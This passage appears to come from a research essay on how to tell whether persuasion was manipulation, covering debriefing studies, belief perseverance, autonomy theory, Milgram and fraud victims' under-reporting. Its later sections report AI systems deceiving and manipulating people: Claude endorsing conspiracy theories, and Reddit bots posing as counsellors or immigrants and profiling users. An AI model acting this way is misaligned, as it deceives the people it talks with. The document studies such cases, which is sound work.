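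Researchers could use signal detection theory to test whether disagreement makes people more accurate or only more suspicious. They could show people on both sides of an issue some messages that contain a known trick and some that don't. Suppose people who agree with the conclusion report manipulation in 30% of the messages with a trick and 10% of the honest ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. If those who disagree report it in 60% and 10%, their d′ is about 1.5, and disagreement has made them better at spotting tricks. If they report it in 60% and 30%, their d′ is still about 0.8, and they are only more inclined to report manipulation.

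## Influence that remains after debriefing

If people judge a persuader more kindly once they agree with its conclusion, researchers could debrief them before asking whether they were manipulated. But this only works if the debriefing also undoes the influence. Someone may learn that a chatbot misled them about a new road and still be inclined to support the road because of what it told them.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

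Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, studied 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to test whether false impressions persist after debriefing. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and received false scores. The researchers then explained that they had set the scores at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given low scores. Observers who had watched the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their false impressions. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

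Ross and colleagues had more success with "process debriefing", in which they also discussed belief perseverance. This generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, proposed a reason why beliefs can survive debriefing. People tend to explain to themselves why something they have learned is true, and the explanation can remain after the evidence is discredited. For example, a student might explain a high score by remembering that her friends confide in her, which is still true after she learns that the score was false.

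To test this idea, they had Stanford students read case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half of the students read that the risk-taker was the successful one, and the rest read that the cautious firefighter was. Some students had to explain the pattern in writing. The researchers then told most of the students that the evidence was made up and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship. Finally, students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on a test. The table shows the first estimate minus the second, in percentage points.

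| Group | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained, no debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Experiment 1: explained, debriefed | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, no debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Experiment 2: no explanation, debriefed | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |
| Experiment 2: explained, debriefed | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |

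After debriefing, 57% of the gap remained in the first experiment. In the second, 48% remained among students who had not written an explanation and 67% among those who had. Writing an explanation had no significant effect on this measure alone, but it did on a score combining three measures. The second experiment had no group that wrote explanations and received no debriefing, so writing may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing rather than protected it from the debriefing. Each group had only 10 to 20 students, so these percentages are rough.

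In interviews afterwards, the students could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it, but they thought the pattern they had read about happened to be the real one. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

This student would presumably have endorsed the belief if asked, and the endorsement would have been sincere and well informed. But students who had read the opposite cases were just as ready to stand by the opposite belief. Anderson and colleagues accept that a particular student may have had good grounds for the belief, since fictitious cases can remind people of real evidence, but the two groups could not both be right.

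### Calculating what remains

Suppose that people's support for the road averages 40 out of 100 before they talk with a chatbot, 60 afterwards and 48 after a debriefing. Then

remaining share = (48 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.4

The debriefing removed 12 of the 20 points and left 8, or 40% of the change. When researchers then ask people whether they endorse the change, those people judge it from 48 rather than from their original 40.

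The average can hide differences between people. Everyone might have kept 8 points of the shift, or 40% of people might have kept all 20 while the others went back to their original 40. In the second case, the people who endorse their new opinion would mostly be those on whom the debriefing had no effect. Their endorsements would be weak evidence of legitimate persuasion, because the original influence would still be fully affecting their judgment.

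### Corrected information that people keep using

In 1994 Johnson and Seifert described a similar problem with corrected news, the continued influence effect, in which people go on using information after learning that it is false. In the traditional experiment, participants read short reports about an event, and a later report retracts an earlier one. For instance, participants might read that paint in a cupboard caused a warehouse fire, then that the cupboard was empty. People who remember the correction may still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke.

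There are two main kinds of explanation. One is that people build a mental model of what happened, in which each part helps to explain the others. Removing the paint leaves the fire without a cause, and people may prefer a wrong cause to none. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, such as arson. The other explanation is that the paint comes to mind easily because it is familiar, while remembering that it was false takes more effort. If so, corrections should become less effective as people forget them, and repeating a falsehood to deny it might even help it persist. Both explanations could be partly right.

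In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They found that correction did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, but the average remaining effect was small (r = −0.05, p = 0.045), about a tenth of a standard deviation. We can't tell from this what share of the original influence remained, because a tenth of a standard deviation could be half of a weak effect or a small fraction of a strong one.

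Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when that source had seemed credible, when people had met the misinformation several times, or when the correction came late. Walter and Tukachinsky think these results fit the mental-model account, though the effects of repetition and delay would also fit the retrieval account. Several of the conditions that weaken corrections seem likely in a long conversation with a chatbot the user trusts.

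*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 attempts at correction and found weaker effects in politics (r = 0.15) and marketing (r = 0.18) than in health (r = 0.27). Corrections were also much less effective against real-world misinformation (0.14) than against misinformation constructed for a study (0.48). Experiments with fictional firefighters may therefore overstate how well debriefing would work after a conversation about immigration or a product. Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work for science misinformation (Chan and Albarracin, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, 2025). Chan and Albarracin's disputed meta-analysis pooled studies of belief perseverance, continued influence and other kinds of correction.

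### Whether ordinary debriefings work

Researchers who expose people to misinformation usually debrief them and assume that this undoes the harm. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by repeating earlier studies of misinformation about COVID-19 and elections with 1,827 participants. One group read misinformation and then answered questions, a second also received a standard debriefing before the questions, and a third read unrelated material.

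Compared with the third group, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had only read the misinformation and 8.4 points higher among those who were also debriefed, so about 59% of the effect remained. Sampling error is large enough that the debriefing may have removed almost none of the effect or well over half of it. Standard debriefings worked more consistently for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

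An experiment with 439 students helps explain what ordinary debriefings lack. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed the students a video of a theft, then asked some of them leading questions that implied the thief had taken a camera (it was a wallet) and that a woman's grey jacket was red. Students then received no debriefing, a typical one that mentioned misinformation in general terms, or an enhanced one that explained how memory errors arise and identified the camera as false but did not mention the jacket. About a week later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows how many of those who had first accepted each falsehood still accepted it.

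| Debriefing | Still said "camera" | Still said "red jacket" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced | 18% | 74% |

The same debriefing corrected the error it named and left the other almost unchanged, so a general explanation of memory errors was apparently not enough. Naming the camera also didn't make the false memory more persistent, although the retrieval account suggests it might have. Yet students who received the enhanced debriefing did not rate it significantly better than other students rated the typical one, on questions such as whether they understood what the researchers were trying to find out. So people's sense that they now understand what happened is a poor sign that a debriefing has worked.

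Clayton and colleagues had better results with a debriefing that included a detailed fact-check and required people to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments, it made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Debriefing people sooner was not enough alone. The researchers recommend testing further whether these changes are sincere and lasting. That seems wise, because people who have just affirmed that a claim is false may feel obliged to give answers that match.

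Longer-term evidence is fairly encouraging. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented stories about COVID-19 and debunking each one. On average, people's ratings of how true the stories were fell from 29 to 21 out of 100. The researchers debriefed everyone because they thought it wrong not to during the pandemic, so the study can't show how far belief would have fallen without debriefing. The follow-up also allowed a stronger comparison. It asked about people's plans, such as whether to get vaccinated, before showing any stories again, and people who had read a false story and its correction were no more inclined to act on it than people who had not yet seen it. But the stories had only small effects on plans to begin with, so the debriefing had little to undo.

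One story, about privacy risks in a contact-tracing app, was harder to correct. After a second debriefing, 22% of participants still believed it. Many more people said they remembered a story but no longer believed it, and such memories need not distort a verdict. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports successful debriefing even after a study of rich false memories, which suggests that vivid memories are not always an obstacle.

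### Explaining the bias or arguing the other side

Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, reused the firefighter example with 366 participants. On a seven-point scale, belief that risk-taking firefighters succeed averaged 4.26 at first, 5.55 after a false study and 5.10 after the researchers retracted it, so 65% of the increase remained.

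The next analysis covered the 251 people whose beliefs had stayed above their starting point. In the group that received no further help, 80% of the change remained, compared with 41% among people who read about belief perseverance and 46% among those who wrote arguments for the opposite view. People who read three ready-made arguments for the opposite view ended slightly below where they had started. Including only people with persistent beliefs inflates the percentages, but the comparison between treatments is fair because people were assigned to them at random.

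Learning about belief perseverance helped less here than process debriefing did in the 1975 experiments. The tasks differed, and people may find it easier to dismiss a false score than an explanation of how firefighters succeed.

The ready-made arguments worked best, but they are a new attempt at persuasion. If a trick moves someone up 20 points and three new arguments move them down 20, they are back where they started, but the trick still influences them. Its effect may return if they later forget the arguments.

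### What to include and what to compare

A debriefing after a conversation with a chatbot should therefore disclose the chatbot's hidden goal, identify the specific claims or tactics it used, and say what was false. It should also give people accurate information to replace the false claims, and explain that an opinion can persist even after the reasons for it have been discredited. If the chatbot misled people by leaving things out, the debriefing should supply the missing information. For instance, the Princeton shoppers learned which books were sponsored, but they would also have needed fair descriptions of the other books to reconsider their choices properly.

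Debriefing may not easily undo the influence of AI systems that help people produce their own arguments. In the writing-assistant experiments, it did not reduce the shift in attitudes, as we might expect if people keep believing explanations they wrote themselves after the evidence for them is discredited. Corrections seem to have worked better after chatbots promoted conspiracy theories, perhaps because there were specific false claims to refute.

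To find out whether a debriefing has worked, researchers need people who never met the influence, and people who met it but received no debriefing before answering. Everyone should answer after the same delay, because influence can fade by itself. It also helps to give the debriefing to some people who never met the influence, as Greenspan and Loftus did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debriefing includes strong arguments against the road:

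| Average support for the road | No debriefing | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Did not talk with the chatbot | 40 | 30 |
| Talked with the chatbot | 60 | 40 |

The people who talked with the chatbot still support the road 10 points more than others who read the same debriefing, which is half of the original 20-point difference. The debriefing seems to have removed all the influence only if we look at their own support, which is back at 40.

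Going back to 40 is also the wrong target if the chatbot mixed tricks with good arguments. People may reasonably keep an opinion because of accurate facts they learned, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot supplied mostly accurate ones. Debriefed people should instead be compared with a group that received the good arguments without the tricks. If that group averages 50, a debriefing that leaves people at 50 has probably removed the tricks' effect, and one that returns them to 40 has made them discard something they had reason to believe.

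## Regret and approval after learning how one was influenced

Suppose a debriefing has taught a person how a chatbot changed their mind and what facts it left out. If they still approve of the change, it may seem odd to insist that the chatbot manipulated them. Some philosophical accounts come close to treating this kind of approval as the test of autonomy.

### Approval as a test

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that having desires about their own desires distinguishes people. He compared two equally addicted people, one who wishes he didn't want the drug and one who is content to want it, and thought the second takes it of his own free will. Gerald Dworkin similarly argued that people are autonomous when they identify with the desires that move them, provided that manipulation or deception didn't produce this identification.

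John Christman made the history of a desire more central. On his later account, roughly, a desire is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting, without distortion, on how they came to have it. Alienation is stronger than mild regret, because the person experiences the desire as foreign and wants to disown it.

His condition concerns what someone would feel if they knew the history. Debriefing people and asking how they feel is an attempt to find out.

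Whether people approve of how they were influenced depends on whether we ask about the change or the method. The patient whose doctor used an inflated risk figure might be furious with the doctor but still glad of the vaccine. The wish for the vaccine is then the patient's own by Christman's standard, but most people would say that the doctor manipulated the patient. Approval of a change is therefore better evidence that the person can now accept it as their own than that nobody manipulated them. Researchers should ask about the change and the method separately.

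### When the influence changes the standards

The standard objection is that a thorough manipulator can also change the standards by which the person later judges the influence. In Alfred Mele's 1995 example, a dean has a philosopher, Beth, brainwashed overnight into sharing the values of a harder-working colleague. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, on reflection, endorses that devotion wholeheartedly. If someone told her about the brainwashing, she might be grateful for it.

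Dworkin and Christman can both reply that Beth's reflection doesn't count because the brainwashing produced it. This is reasonable, but it makes the test hard to use. Before counting someone's approval, a researcher would have to know whether the influence had distorted the person's judgment, which is much of what the researcher hoped to learn by asking.

The objection matters less for brief influence. A ten-minute chat about a tax policy is unlikely to replace a person's values, so they will judge it mostly by standards they already had. The objection is more worrying for a companion chatbot that someone has confided in for a year. But even a brief chat may change how people judge its tactics, if agreeing with its conclusion makes the tactics seem fairer.

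Disapproval can also be misleading, since a cult recruiter might teach members to feel alienated from everything their parents taught them, including what the parents taught honestly.

### How people justify what they did

People may also approve of an influence because they don't want to think they were foolish. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people find it uncomfortable to hold clashing thoughts, such as "I am sensible" and "I wasted my afternoon", and that they often reduce this "cognitive dissonance" by changing one of them, for example by deciding that the afternoon was worthwhile.

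Aronson and Mills (1959) tested a version of this called effort justification. They invited 63 college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, others read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to a recorded discussion that the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion most favourably.

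If influence works the same way, people might approve more of manipulation that cost them more. A customer who paid £2,000 for a course after a high-pressure sales call has a stronger motive to find it valuable than one who paid £20.

Biased memories can help people justify their choices. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) found that people who had chosen between two options later tended to attribute good features to the one they had picked and bad features to the one they had rejected. When Henkel and Mather (2007) misled people about which option they had chosen, those people's memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen. So someone who accepts a choice as their own may remember it as better than it was, even if they never made it.

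Some of the classic evidence for dissonance has not held up well. A 2024 replication across 39 laboratories had students write essays against their own views. Dissonance theory predicts that students who are given a choice about writing the essay should shift their attitudes more towards it. Students' attitudes did shift towards what they had written, but those given a choice did not shift more. I therefore think self-justification is a plausible reason why some people approve of how they were influenced, but I would not assume that it explains any particular person's approval.

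### Milgram's participants

The best-known case of people approving of an experiment that deceived them comes from Stanley Milgram's research at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers they were helping to study punishment and learning. They gave what appeared to be increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room, who was an actor and received none. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter urged them on, eventually with "You have no other choice, you must go on." In the best-known version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

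Milgram later mailed participants a questionnaire. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 43% were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* adds that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over. Milgram reported in 1964 that 92% of participants had replied, and that those who hadn't differed mainly in being younger. Non-response can't explain the result, because even if everyone who didn't reply was sorry, about 76% of all participants would still have been glad or very glad.

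The circumstances of the survey are a bigger problem. Gina Perry studied the recordings and documents in Yale's archive, interviewed former participants, and found significant discrepancies between what Milgram published about debriefing and what happened. Her findings, published in *Deception and Illusion in Milgram's Accounts of the Obedience Experiments* (2013), contradict Discover's article and the long-held belief among psychologists that participants learned the truth straight after the experiment.

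*Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments in introductory social psychology* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) summarises Gina Perry's findings. About 600 people, roughly three-quarters of the participants, went home believing they had shocked a man. Most learned the full story only in July 1962, from a report that Milgram mailed with a questionnaire.

Before that, most had apparently been told a different lie. According to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, the experimenter told them that the labels on the shock machine were meant for mice and small rats, so the man had suffered less than he seemed to. Milgram feared that word would spread around New Haven if he told participants the truth. One participant later checked the obituaries to see whether he had helped to kill the man.

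Many people therefore answered the questionnaire soon after learning that they had hurt nobody, and some of their gladness may have been relief. The survey came after disclosure, as the approval test requires, but the report that disclosed the deception also gave people a reason to approve of it by explaining why it had been necessary.

In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) studied the comments participants wrote on the questionnaire. They argue that participants were happy because the experimenter had convinced them they were contributing to worthwhile science. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants were troubled while they couldn't see the study's scientific benefit, and became content once Milgram had persuaded them of it.

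If this is right, Milgram supplied the standard by which participants judged what he had done to them, as the objection about thorough manipulators describes. But people can be glad for good reasons even when someone else gave them those reasons. The experiments became some of the most influential in psychology, and a participant might sensibly value having helped. Milgram could have separated the effect of the facts from the effect of his justification by sending a random half of the participants a plain account of the deception and the other half his defence of it.

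The British Psychological Society describes the survey answers as delayed justifications influenced by the debriefing, and contrasts them with interviews that recorded participants' immediate explanations of their behaviour. Hollander and Turowetz, who analysed those interviews, disagree with Haslam and colleagues about what participants' accounts show.

Self-justification doesn't explain the survey results especially well. People who went to 450 volts had more to justify than those who refused, so we might expect them to be gladder they took part, but Discover reports little difference between the two groups. However, the obedient participants may have had a worse time, which could have cancelled out the effect.

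It is also unclear what participants were approving of when they said they were glad to have taken part. They could have been glad to have been deceived, to have helped science or to have learned something about themselves. A man could be glad of the experience because it taught him to stand up to authority, and still bitterly regret not doing so at the time. Griggs and Whitehead report Perry's view that only about half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, so some had little deception to forgive.

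The percentages can also hide serious regret. If about 92% of 800 people replied, 1.3% of them is around ten people. The other respondents' approval doesn't show that the experiment was acceptable for those ten.

### Other deceived participants

Later surveys found that people were similarly content after less extreme deceptions. Smith and Richardson (1983) surveyed 464 students who had taken part in psychology experiments. Students whose experiments involved deception reported enjoying them more and learning more from them than the other students did. But the students had not been randomly assigned to deception, so the difference may have arisen because studies with an elaborate cover story are more interesting than filling in forms.

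Epley and Huff (1998) found that deceived participants reported few bad effects, but learning about the deception made them more suspicious of psychological research for months. People can therefore say that they don't mind having been deceived and still trust the deceivers less. Researchers who ask only whether participants enjoyed the study would miss this loss of trust.

These participants had agreed to be in an experiment, usually about something trivial, and got an explanation from someone they had reason to trust. A customer who discovers that a company's chatbot misled them about a loan has agreed to much less and has more to lose. I expect such customers to be far less content, though we can't estimate how much less from the surveys of students.

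### Regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

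Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The classifiers also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They detected such signs in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs (roughly 720) and 0.018% for actions (roughly 270).

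To see how users felt, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
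| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users seem to have liked these conversations at the time, and to have liked them less once they regretted what followed. However, the classifiers identified distorted actions and value judgments partly by signs of regret. As Sharma and colleagues recognise, conversations selected partly because the user complained will have lower ratings. The table therefore can't show how many users came to regret acting on Claude's advice.

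The result for beliefs was different. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief, and this group gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. They had not learned that the belief was false, so their approval doesn't meet Christman's condition.

Users who regretted their actions mostly regretted sending messages to romantic interests, former partners or relatives that Claude had written or helped them write. Afterwards some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". This sounds very much like alienation in Christman's sense, since they were disowning words they had chosen to send.

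But many of these messages led to arguments, rejection or the other person blocking the user. Someone whose scripted message won a warm reply might never have felt that it wasn't theirs, although Claude had written just as much of it. Regret may therefore depend on how things turned out as well as on how the person was influenced. To separate the two, researchers could ask users, before the reply arrives and again afterwards, how far the message expressed what they wanted to say.

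The study probably missed much of the regret, because it could detect only what users told Claude in the same conversation. It would not have counted the regret of someone who realised a month later that they had ended a good relationship. Users who click the feedback buttons may also differ from other users, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which part the user liked.

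Much of this influence would not count as manipulation. Anthropic says that users typically asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance, and that Claude wasn't pushing them in a particular direction. Regret about handing over a decision is different from regret about being tricked, though one user's comment, "you made me do stupid things", could express either.

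### The Reddit experiment

A community can also object after learning how its members were influenced. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or experience, such as being a trauma counsellor or an immigrant. The system also inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored its arguments accordingly.

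The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Moderators and users objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

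None of this shows whether the people who were persuaded regretted it. The forum has an unusually good record of who they were, because users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Someone could have asked these users after the disclosure whether they still held the new view and whether they minded how they had come to it, but I know of no such survey.

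The persuaded users' answers could easily have differed from the forum's. One user might keep a new opinion about public transport because the argument was sound, yet be angry that the AI had invented a life story. Another might not mind the invention. The people who complained publicly were probably those who minded most, and many of them may never have read one of the AI's comments before the disclosure.

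The community's objections don't depend on whether the persuaded users felt regret, though. A forum like this works only if people can assume that someone who claims to be a trauma counsellor is one. If the experiment damaged that trust, it also harmed people whose opinions never changed, and they were entitled to object. The objections are good evidence that the experiment broke the forum's rules and expectations, but poor evidence of how many people the AI manipulated.

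### Regret that costs something

Saying whether they regret a choice has no consequences for people, so they may claim regret to please the researcher or deny it to save face. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by offering people a chance to undo the choice. In the Princeton shopping experiments, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points after debriefing in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot.

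That offer measures something narrower than regret. People will normally give up what they chose only if

value of the alternative − value of what they have > trouble of switching

The only alternative to keeping the book was a dollar. A reader who resented the chatbot's steering and wished they had picked a different novel might have kept the promoted book because it was still worth more than a dollar to them. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would have been a more direct test.

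Suppose a chatbot persuades one randomly chosen group of customers to take an electricity tariff by lying about a deadline, while an honest chatbot sells the same tariff to another. Researchers then tell everyone exactly how their chatbot worked and offer to let them cancel.

| | Chatbot that lied | Honest chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they regret the choice | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
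| Switch when it is free | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Switch when it costs £10 | 9% | 4% | 5 points |

The honest group is necessary because some people change their minds about any purchase. The lie raised stated regret by 30 points but free switching by only 12. The regret could still have been sincere despite this gap, since some customers might have resented the lie but thought the tariff was a good one, and others might have meant to switch and never got round to it. To estimate how much inertia matters, researchers could cancel the contract for a random half of the customers unless they asked to keep it, and leave it in place for the rest unless they asked to cancel.

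Opinions are harder to test this way, but people can still act on them in ways that involve some sacrifice. A Reddit user could publicly withdraw a delta, or a participant whose view of a charity had changed could decide whether to let a donation stand. A message to a former partner can't be unsent, so a researcher may be able to record only regret.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of whether people mean what they say than of whether anyone manipulated them. Some Claude users who acted on false beliefs lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, and most of them kept those beliefs.

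## Fraud victims who do not say they were defrauded

Fraud leaves records, so researchers can ask people whom investigators have identified as victims what happened, and check their answers. In most of these surveys, fewer than half of the victims said they had lost money to a fraud, even though losing money ought to make it easier to recognise that someone has misled you.

### What known victims say

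Shadel and Pak (2007), in *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, describe a 2003 survey in which AARP, an American advocacy organisation for older people, asked known fraud victims whether they had ever lost more than $1,000 "in a consumer fraud or swindle". All of them had lost at least that much. Half of the lottery-fraud victims said yes, but only 27% of the investment-fraud victims did.

Shadel and Pak, who worked for AARP, tried to get more accurate answers by varying the question. They telephoned 80 known victims of investment fraud and 80 known victims of lottery fraud, in which a caller typically announces a win or sells tickets for a winning lottery. Some questions used words such as "fraud" or "swindle", and others described an event. About a third of each group heard each version, and every question covered the previous three years.

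| Question, shortened | Lottery victims | Investment victims |
|---|---|---|
| Were you the subject of a consumer fraud? | 56% | 20% |
| Were you the victim of a major scam or swindle? | 36% | 19% |
| Has a caller tried to swindle you? | 68% | 32% |
| Did you go along with it? | 14% | 11% |
| Has a caller offered you a lottery win or winning tickets? | 74% | – |
| Did you buy, or try to buy, the ticket? | 15% | – |
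| Have you sent money to an unfamiliar caller to enter a lottery? | 16% | – |
| Has a caller lied to get you into a phony investment? | – | 54% |
| Did you invest, or try to? | – | 29% |
| Have you invested after a call from a company new to you? | – | 23% |

Each percentage comes from fewer than 30 people, so the smaller differences mean little. But lottery victims were much more likely to say that a caller had approached them than that they had paid. Not many more people admitted paying when they were asked about a specific payment without any mention of fraud.

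The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) found that 20% to 60% of victims acknowledged the fraud, depending on the question. Its 165 victims came from lists held by a call centre that worked with law enforcement. The researchers confirmed that each had lost at least $1,000, and some had lost more than $1 million. The study shares two researchers and much of its questionnaire with Shadel and Pak's survey, so it is not really independent confirmation.

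For Pak and Shadel's larger AARP Foundation study, Woelfel Research interviewed 723 victims by telephone in 2010. Their names came from law enforcement lists. According to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011), 56% of victims under 55 acknowledged the fraud, compared with 37% of those over 55.

Acknowledging a fraud to an interviewer is different from reporting it to the authorities, because people can know that someone cheated them and still see no point in calling the police. In the same study, 44% of the younger victims and a quarter of the older ones had reported the fraud, according to HousingWire's *Senior fraud victims likely to remain silent*. In a more recent survey by AARP (2025), only 21% of people who described themselves as fraud victims had told local police.

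### Asking the public about specific events

Other surveys start with the general public and ask about events before asking about fraud. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013) asked people about a dozen kinds of suspicious offer. ThinkAdvisor's *Scammers Salivate Over Americans' Investing Ignorance* (2013) gives examples such as a foreign email promising a fortune in return for a deposit, and an "educational" investment meeting that turned out to be a sales pitch. Eleven percent of respondents had lost money in what was probably a fraud, but when asked directly, only 4% said they had been a victim of fraud.

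The FINRA Foundation therefore estimates that over 60% of victims under-report fraud (1 − 4/11 is 64%). This estimate counts every loss as a fraud, although some people may have made a bad but legal purchase after a sales pitch. If only 8 of the 11 percentage points were frauds, half of the victims (4 of 8) would have acknowledged being defrauded.

AARP found a larger gap. In 2021 it asked Americans whether they had paid money in any of 26 situations that were scams, without calling them scams. The next year it asked 890 people who had said yes whether they had lost money to a scam in the same period, and 81% said no. Older people were again less likely to acknowledge a loss (16% of those aged 50 and over, compared with 23% of younger adults).

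Nobody verified these people's original answers, and people make mistakes when they answer a long list of questions. Suppose people wrongly say yes to 1% of questions. With 26 questions, about 23% of people who had never paid a scammer would still say yes at least once (1 − 0.99²⁶). They would then answer correctly the following year, and AARP would count them as victims who didn't acknowledge the fraud. Shanks identified the same problem in studies that pick out "unaware" participants afterwards. Such mistakes could account for a good part of the 81%, though probably not most of it.

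The US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a more careful survey in 2017. Interviewers first asked whether people had paid for particular things, such as a prize or a job, and whether they had got what they were promised. They asked "Do you think you were a victim of fraud?" only towards the end. Among people whose earlier answers indicated fraud, the share who said yes ranged from 69% for charity fraud to 83% for employment fraud (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) Supplemental Fraud Survey*).

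These rates are much higher than those among known victims, probably because anyone who denied paying, or thought they had got what they paid for, had dropped out before the final question. A person still waiting for an investment to pay off might never have been counted. The survey therefore shows that most people who know they paid for nothing call it fraud, but it provides little evidence about those who haven't realised.

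### Why victims say no

Victims who don't know that an offer was fraudulent have no reason to hide that they accepted it, so they should report the payment and deny only the fraud. Many people in the FINRA Foundation and AARP surveys did this. But only 23% of Shadel and Pak's investment victims said they had invested after a call from an unfamiliar company, even though that question doesn't mention fraud. Some of the others may have answered correctly, if their fraud was more than three years old or didn't begin with a telephone call. Ignorance of the fraud can't explain why any other victims didn't mention the investment.

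Forgetting could explain why some victims didn't report their payments, especially small ones. Langton and colleagues report that victims of charity fraud lost an average of $70, and many people would forget a $70 donation within a year. Forgetting is a poor explanation for not reporting a loss of $1,000 or more. It also doesn't easily explain why lottery victims remembered the call but not the purchase. However, con artists often call the same people repeatedly, so some victims may have remembered a different call.

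Shame fits that pattern better, because paying a fraudulent caller is more embarrassing than receiving the call. People who believe they are hard to fool, or who have since justified the payment to themselves, have a further reason to play it down. The FINRA Foundation's *The Non-Traditional Costs of Financial Fraud* reports that almost half of fraud victims blame themselves. But only people who acknowledge the fraud can be asked whether they blame themselves for it, so this finding doesn't establish that shame keeps others silent. Known victims may also have been wary of discussing their finances with another stranger on the telephone after losing money to one.

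Older fraud victims are less likely to acknowledge that they were defrauded, but their lower rate of acknowledgement doesn't show why. They might forget more, feel more embarrassed, or worry that their families will take control of their money if they admit a mistake.

People can also remember a payment and know that something was wrong, but not want to call themselves victims or their experience a crime. In *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (2014), Beals randomly assigned 3,000 adults to a survey presented as about crime, consumer purchases or fraud in general. All three versions then asked the same questions about 20 types of fraud. In the crime version, which began with questions about robbery and assault, 24% reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 28% in the general version.

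Beals suggests that thinking about violent crime led people to count only the most serious cases as fraud. The effect was much larger among people who placed themselves high on the social ladder. Their estimated fraud rate was 23% in the crime version and 39% in the general one. They may have been reluctant to see themselves as crime victims, although Beals says the mechanism is unknown. The overall difference was small compared with the gaps in the surveys of known victims. But all three versions used the word "defrauded", so the experiment can't show how many more people would have described the same events if the questions had left it out.

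Continued belief in the offer probably matters most when a fraud resembles bad luck. Honest investments can also lose money, whereas a promised lottery prize either arrives or doesn't. Shadel and Pak report that investment victims often blamed "a downturn in the market" or told AARP's volunteers that "you have to be patient with investing". This could explain why investment victims acknowledged fraud less often than lottery victims when asked general questions.

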